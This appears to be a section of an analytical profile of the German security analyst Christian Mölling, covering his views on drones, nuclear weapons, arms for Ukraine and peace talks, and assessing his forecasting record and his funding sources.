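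By 2023 Mölling's advice on technology had become rather conservative. In *Preventing the Next War* he and Schütz judged existing weapons generally good enough against Russia and wanted to improve them step by step. Small drones were the exception, because the Bundeswehr could buy them quickly. He and Schütz complained that German rules restricted or banned flying tactical drones over soldiers in training.

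The army has since moved in the same direction. According to dpa's *German army head seeks rapid growth in use of drones, unmanned systems* (2026), the new German brigade in Lithuania used 350 drones in an exercise with around 2,900 soldiers, about one for every eight soldiers. But the advice to order everything at once suits drones poorly. Juraj Majcin, an analyst at the EPC, points out in the collection that they go out of date as soon as the enemy finds a countermeasure, and that some also deteriorate in storage. He recommends long contracts that keep a factory producing at a low rate and let it switch to newer models. This would give companies the certainty that Mölling and Schütz wanted for them, without the army stockpiling drones that go out of date.

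In their 2026 essay, the two men call it an immediate priority to make European forces' digital systems work together, including those for intelligence, command and targeting. They don't mention artificial intelligence or say how much of a decision to attack should be left to a machine. The Bundeswehr has begun to answer such questions. In the interview *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* ("Sovereignty does not mean autarky", Locker and Brink 2026), General Michael Vetter discussed the Bundeswehr's new AI concept and why it insists on its own operating system for drones.

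A German system gives Berlin control over its own drones, but if every ally builds its own, that could work against what Mölling and Schütz want. Ten armies with ten systems need 45 separate links to all exchange data with each other. If they agree on a common standard, each army has to build only one link.

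## What part does he play in German public debate?

Mölling first reached the public through newspaper articles, many written with Claudia Major. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has also appeared regularly on podcasts and television, where presenters ask him about Russia's intentions as well as European armies.

### From opinion pages to podcasts

He and Major have written for the weekly *Die Zeit* since 2014. His 2019 DGAP CV also lists their articles in *Der Tagesspiegel*, *Handelsblatt* and the Swiss *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. In many of these articles, they called on Germany to do more. On 25 May 2017, the day Donald Trump scolded NATO leaders in Brussels about their spending, *Zeit Online* published their article "On NATO, Trump is right". They argued that it was dangerous, and unfair to the Americans, for Europeans to let the United States pay for their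 security. A year later, in *Der Tagesspiegel*, they urged Berlin to "finally say YES" to President Macron's plan for a group of European states that would prepare to intervene in crises together.

By 2019 Mölling had already appeared on ARD and ZDF, the two national public broadcasters, and on five other channels. In August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul, he told the regional paper *Neue Westfälische* that the West had failed completely.

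Demand for him grew sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, according to a Table.Media profile. He became a regular guest on the magazine *Stern*'s podcast "Ukraine – Die Lage" ("Ukraine: the situation"), where he took over from Carlo Masala, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. According to the London Speaker Bureau, a wider audience now knows him from "Die Lage international", a podcast on world affairs.

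A podcast guest has to explain last night's attack before anyone has reliable information, while the writer of an opinion article picks a subject he knows and has days to check it. The guest also faces a wider range of questions. Mölling's CV lists armed forces, arms control, the EU and NATO among his fields, but not Russia, and his languages are German, English and French. He is captioned "security expert" both when he discusses ammunition stocks, where he can draw on his own research, and when he discusses what Putin wants, where he presumably relies much more on other people's.

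### Against a German atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are closer to his work. His thesis dealt partly with non-proliferation, and in 2008 and 2009 he worked on a project about the EU's position at the upcoming review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Germany has renounced nuclear weapons. In February 2018, he and Major complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* that Germany had nothing to say about nuclear weapons.

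That changed in January 2026, when Trump threatened to annex Greenland. Brigadier General Frank Pieper, director of strategy at the Bundeswehr's staff college in Hamburg, wrote on LinkedIn that Germany needed tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. He argued that even the strongest conventional army in Europe would not be enough, because Germany could no longer trust the United States.

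When *Stern* asked Mölling whether Germany could build a nuclear bomb, he said it would be relatively simple technically, since the country had the engineers and could enrich uranium. *The road to the bomb (II)*, an article on a news site critical of German foreign policy, reports his answer and also cites an estimate by a veteran of the Jülich nuclear research centre. He estimated that the enrichment plant at Gronau could produce about 17 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for some 340 warheads at 50 kilograms each, and that Germany could have its first weapons within three years.

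Three weeks after that interview, on 13 February, Mölling argued in *Der Spiegel* that Germany should not acquire nuclear weapons. Lindsay (2026) summarises his reasons in *In der Debatte*, a press review by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Chancellor Merz's CDU. A nuclear weapon protects a country only if opponents believe the country might use it. Germany has no nuclear strategy and would also have to find the political resolve and public support. It would spend a great deal of money, break treaties, alarm its neighbours and risk strong reactions from Washington and Moscow. Mölling recommended conventional strength and close partnerships, but he welcomed the debate because it could clarify what principles Germany's security policy should follow.

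The three-year estimate supports his case more than Pieper's. Germany would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it had a warhead. It would also need missiles or submarines that could survive a Russian first strike, and these take far longer to build than a bomb. During those years, its allies would have a reason to abandon it, and it would have nothing to replace them with. Roderich Kiesewetter, a CDU foreign policy specialist, added that Germany would have to reopen the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990, which settled the terms of reunification, and with it the question of reparations for the Second World War.

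Six days later, Berthold Kohler of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* responded to the other half of Mölling's argument, though Lindsay's summary of his response does not mention Mölling. Kohler argued that Russia uses its nuclear weapons to shield a conventional war, and that fear of them has already made Germany hesitate to help Ukraine. If the American guarantee goes, he argued, more tanks will not remove that fear, and the French and British arsenals do not come close to the American one. Germany can renounce the bomb, but in his view that will not keep the American guarantee in place or stop others from arming. He did not demand a German bomb, but he thought it negligent not to consider one.

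The two sides disagree most about whose nuclear threat Moscow would believe. Mölling doubts that Germany could make its own threat credible. But a country that threatens to use nuclear weapons in its own defence is easier to believe than an ally that would have to risk its own cities for someone else, which is why France built its own weapons. Close partnerships therefore have the same credibility problem that Mölling sees in a national bomb. Peter Neumann, writing in *Der Tagesspiegel*, agreed with Mölling that a German bomb was unrealistic and preferred a European umbrella, but noted that Europeans have not settled who would control it. Berlin has wanted a say over the use of French weapons, and Paris has refused. Mölling's case against the bomb is strong on the drawbacks of acquiring one, but his alternative answers Kohler only if France and Britain are prepared to go much further than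 they have.

### Missiles for Ukraine and talks with Putin

In early 2024 Germans were arguing about whether to send Ukraine the Taurus, a German cruise missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. Ukraine wanted it, but Chancellor Scholz refused. That February the press review Perlentaucher quoted Mölling dismissing the idea that nuclear weapons would fall on Germany if it supplied the missile. Erich Vad, a retired brigadier general who advised Angela Merkel on military policy, takes the opposite view in *Ernstfall für Deutschland* ("Germany's emergency"), arguing that arms deliveries to Ukraine could become very dangerous for Germany.

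Britain and France had been supplying similar missiles since 2023. In November 2024 Ukraine began firing Western missiles into Russia, and Moscow responded by launching a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. This fits Mölling's view better, but it doesn't refute Vad's. If each new kind of weapon carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still be about a 90% chance of supplying ten without one. The two men probably disagree less about what has happened so far than about how much risk is acceptable.

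By November 2026 the debate was about peace talks. Trump had just met Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev and promised a "big agreement" that might cover all of Europe, according to ZDFheute's *Trump zu Deal mit Russland* (2026). American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators then met in Abu Dhabi, where Russia again rejected a ceasefire and demanded new terms for European security as a whole.

On 12 November Mölling said on ZDF's talk show "Maybrit Illner" that things were going well from Putin's point of view, so Putin had no great interest in a quick settlement, according to Gottschling's *Bei Maybrit Illner* (2026) on news.de. The war correspondent Katrin Eigendorf agreed that Putin was in control. Amira Mohamed Ali, who leads the BSW, a small party that opposes arms deliveries to Ukraine, disagreed. According to Express's *„Zynische Haltung“* (2026), the CDU politician Armin Laschet sharply attacked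 her, and the other guests also doubted that peace would come soon.

Nobody outside the Kremlin can check a claim about what Putin wants. Russia's refusal of a ceasefire fits Mölling's reading, but a government that wanted a settlement and was holding out for better terms would also refuse. Even if Mölling is right, the policy conclusion isn't obvious. If time favours Russia, Ukraine's supporters can conclude either that they should arm Ukraine faster or that Ukraine should settle before the terms get worse.

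### How good are his predictions?

Some of his public statements are old enough to check.

In January 2025 he told *Der Tagesspiegel* that the Kremlin did not rule out a meeting with Trump, but he doubted that Putin would accept a ceasefire along the existing front line, because Russia claimed much more land than it held. Trump and Putin met in Alaska that August. There was still no such ceasefire in November 2026, so Mölling had been right, apparently for the reason he gave. Viply's *ZDF-Talkshow "Maybrit Illner"* (2026), a preview of that month's programme, described Trump as preparing Ukraine to give up territory.

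In November 2023 he told the *Westfalen-Blatt*, another regional paper, that the current offensive would not end the war. This was also correct, but Ukraine's counteroffensive had visibly stalled by then and few people would have predicted otherwise.

In April 2015 he and Major published an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* headlined "The European army is coming". Editors often write the headlines, and this one doesn't fit his other work. That June he explained in *Zeit Online* why the efforts then under way would not produce such an army, and in 2018 he and Major called a European army premature in *Le Monde*. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, though if they only meant that armies would grow together, the Dutch brigades in German divisions partly support it. His 2014 forecast about NATO's 2 per cent target was also wrong for most of the alliance.

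That makes two hits and two misses. With so few forecasts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. It also assumes that the forecasts are independent, but both hits were predictions that the war would go on. Correctly predicting a change would be better evidence of expertise, because anyone who had said every month since January 2025 that there would be no ceasefire on the front line would have been right every time up to the November talks, without knowing anything about Russia.

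Both misses concern how far European governments would cooperate or how much they would spend. That is his own field, so his specialist knowledge did not prevent them. But these cases come from headlines and press reviews, which tend to feature striking remarks. A fair test would record each forecast with a deadline from every podcast episode and compare his record with the simple rule that next month will look like this one. He would also need to give probabilities, because "I doubt it" could mean a 40 per cent chance or a 5 per cent chance.

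It is too early to judge whether his statement of November 2026 was right. Later that month, the guests on ARD's "Caren Miosga" also strongly doubted that Putin was willing to negotiate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *ARD-Talk „Caren Miosga“*. Mölling's view is therefore common in German studios, though this does not make it correct.

### Who has paid for his work

Public bodies paid for most of the projects on Mölling's CV. The foreign ministries and NATO commissioned work from DGAP. The European Parliament financed four projects between 2010 and 2017, the Swiss defence ministry two in 2008 and 2009, and the Finnish defence ministry one in 2016. In the private sector, Airbus paid for the GMF conference project in 2016, and Mölling has advised companies and investors.

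Entries like these show that a client might have had an interest in a particular answer. Showing bias would require further evidence, for instance that his views changed after a payment or that he treated a client more gently than comparable experts did.

The timing of the Airbus project gives readers a reason to look closely at Mölling's views, but it is weak evidence that the company influenced him. In July 2017, the year after the project, he and Major welcomed the plan for a Franco-German fighter as "a revolution for Europe's defence industry". Airbus was the obvious German company to build it and later became the German partner in the programme. However, Mölling had been calling for joint European aircraft since his 2013 articles on drones, and in 2023 he and Torben Schütz warned that the same fighter would come too late, a warning Airbus is unlikely to have welcomed. Airbus's money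 also went to a GMF project and not necessarily to him.

In 2015 the European Parliament paid for a study, led by Mölling, of how well the European Defence Agency's projects for pooling and sharing equipment were going. The agency was still paying for his European Defence Monitoring project at the time, so he was in effect reporting to parliament on a client. He did not hide this, since his CV lists both projects, but a reader has to compare the dates to notice the overlap.

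The German Foreign Office financed two of Mölling's projects on arms control in 2016 and 2017. In September 2017 he and Major wrote for Carnegie Europe that German arms control still followed Cold War habits and that Berlin needed a new strategy. This public criticism suggests that the funding did not buy praise in this case, although some officials may have wanted him to push for change.

State funders may influence defence research more than the arms industry does, although the industry usually attracts more suspicion. They can do so without putting pressure on anyone. Defence ministries, NATO and the European Defence Agency all want to know what European forces lack and how to supply it, so researchers who depend on their contracts become very good at answering that question. None of these funders pays for studies of whether Europe could manage with fewer weapons. According to his CV,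 Mölling had advised the SPD, the CDU and the Greens by 2019. The CV does not list the AfD or the Left, which both voted against sending Ukraine heavy weapons in 2022.

The same doubt applies to the media's choice of guests. In 2022 the philosopher Richard David Precht and the social psychologist Harald Welzer accused the leading German media of pushing almost unanimously for arms deliveries to Ukraine. Journalists replied that the two had little evidence. Counting guests would only partly settle the dispute. If nine in ten invited experts favour the deliveries, editors may be filtering out dissent, or nine in ten people who study the subject may hold that view. Finding out which would also require a survey of the researchers who are not invited.

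"Maybrit Illner" did invite a dissenter that November, but she was a party leader, and the guest presented as an expert was on the other side. Vad's rank and experience would have made the two positions more equal in authority. One evening isn't enough to judge German television by, but viewers who see that arrangement every week may mistake a political disagreement for one between knowledge and opinion.

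The audience also learns little about the experts. The preview introduced Mölling as a security expert from the European Policy Centre but did not mention EDINA or his advice to private companies. Medical journals print such interests next to the article, and a broadcaster could do the same on the programme's web page.
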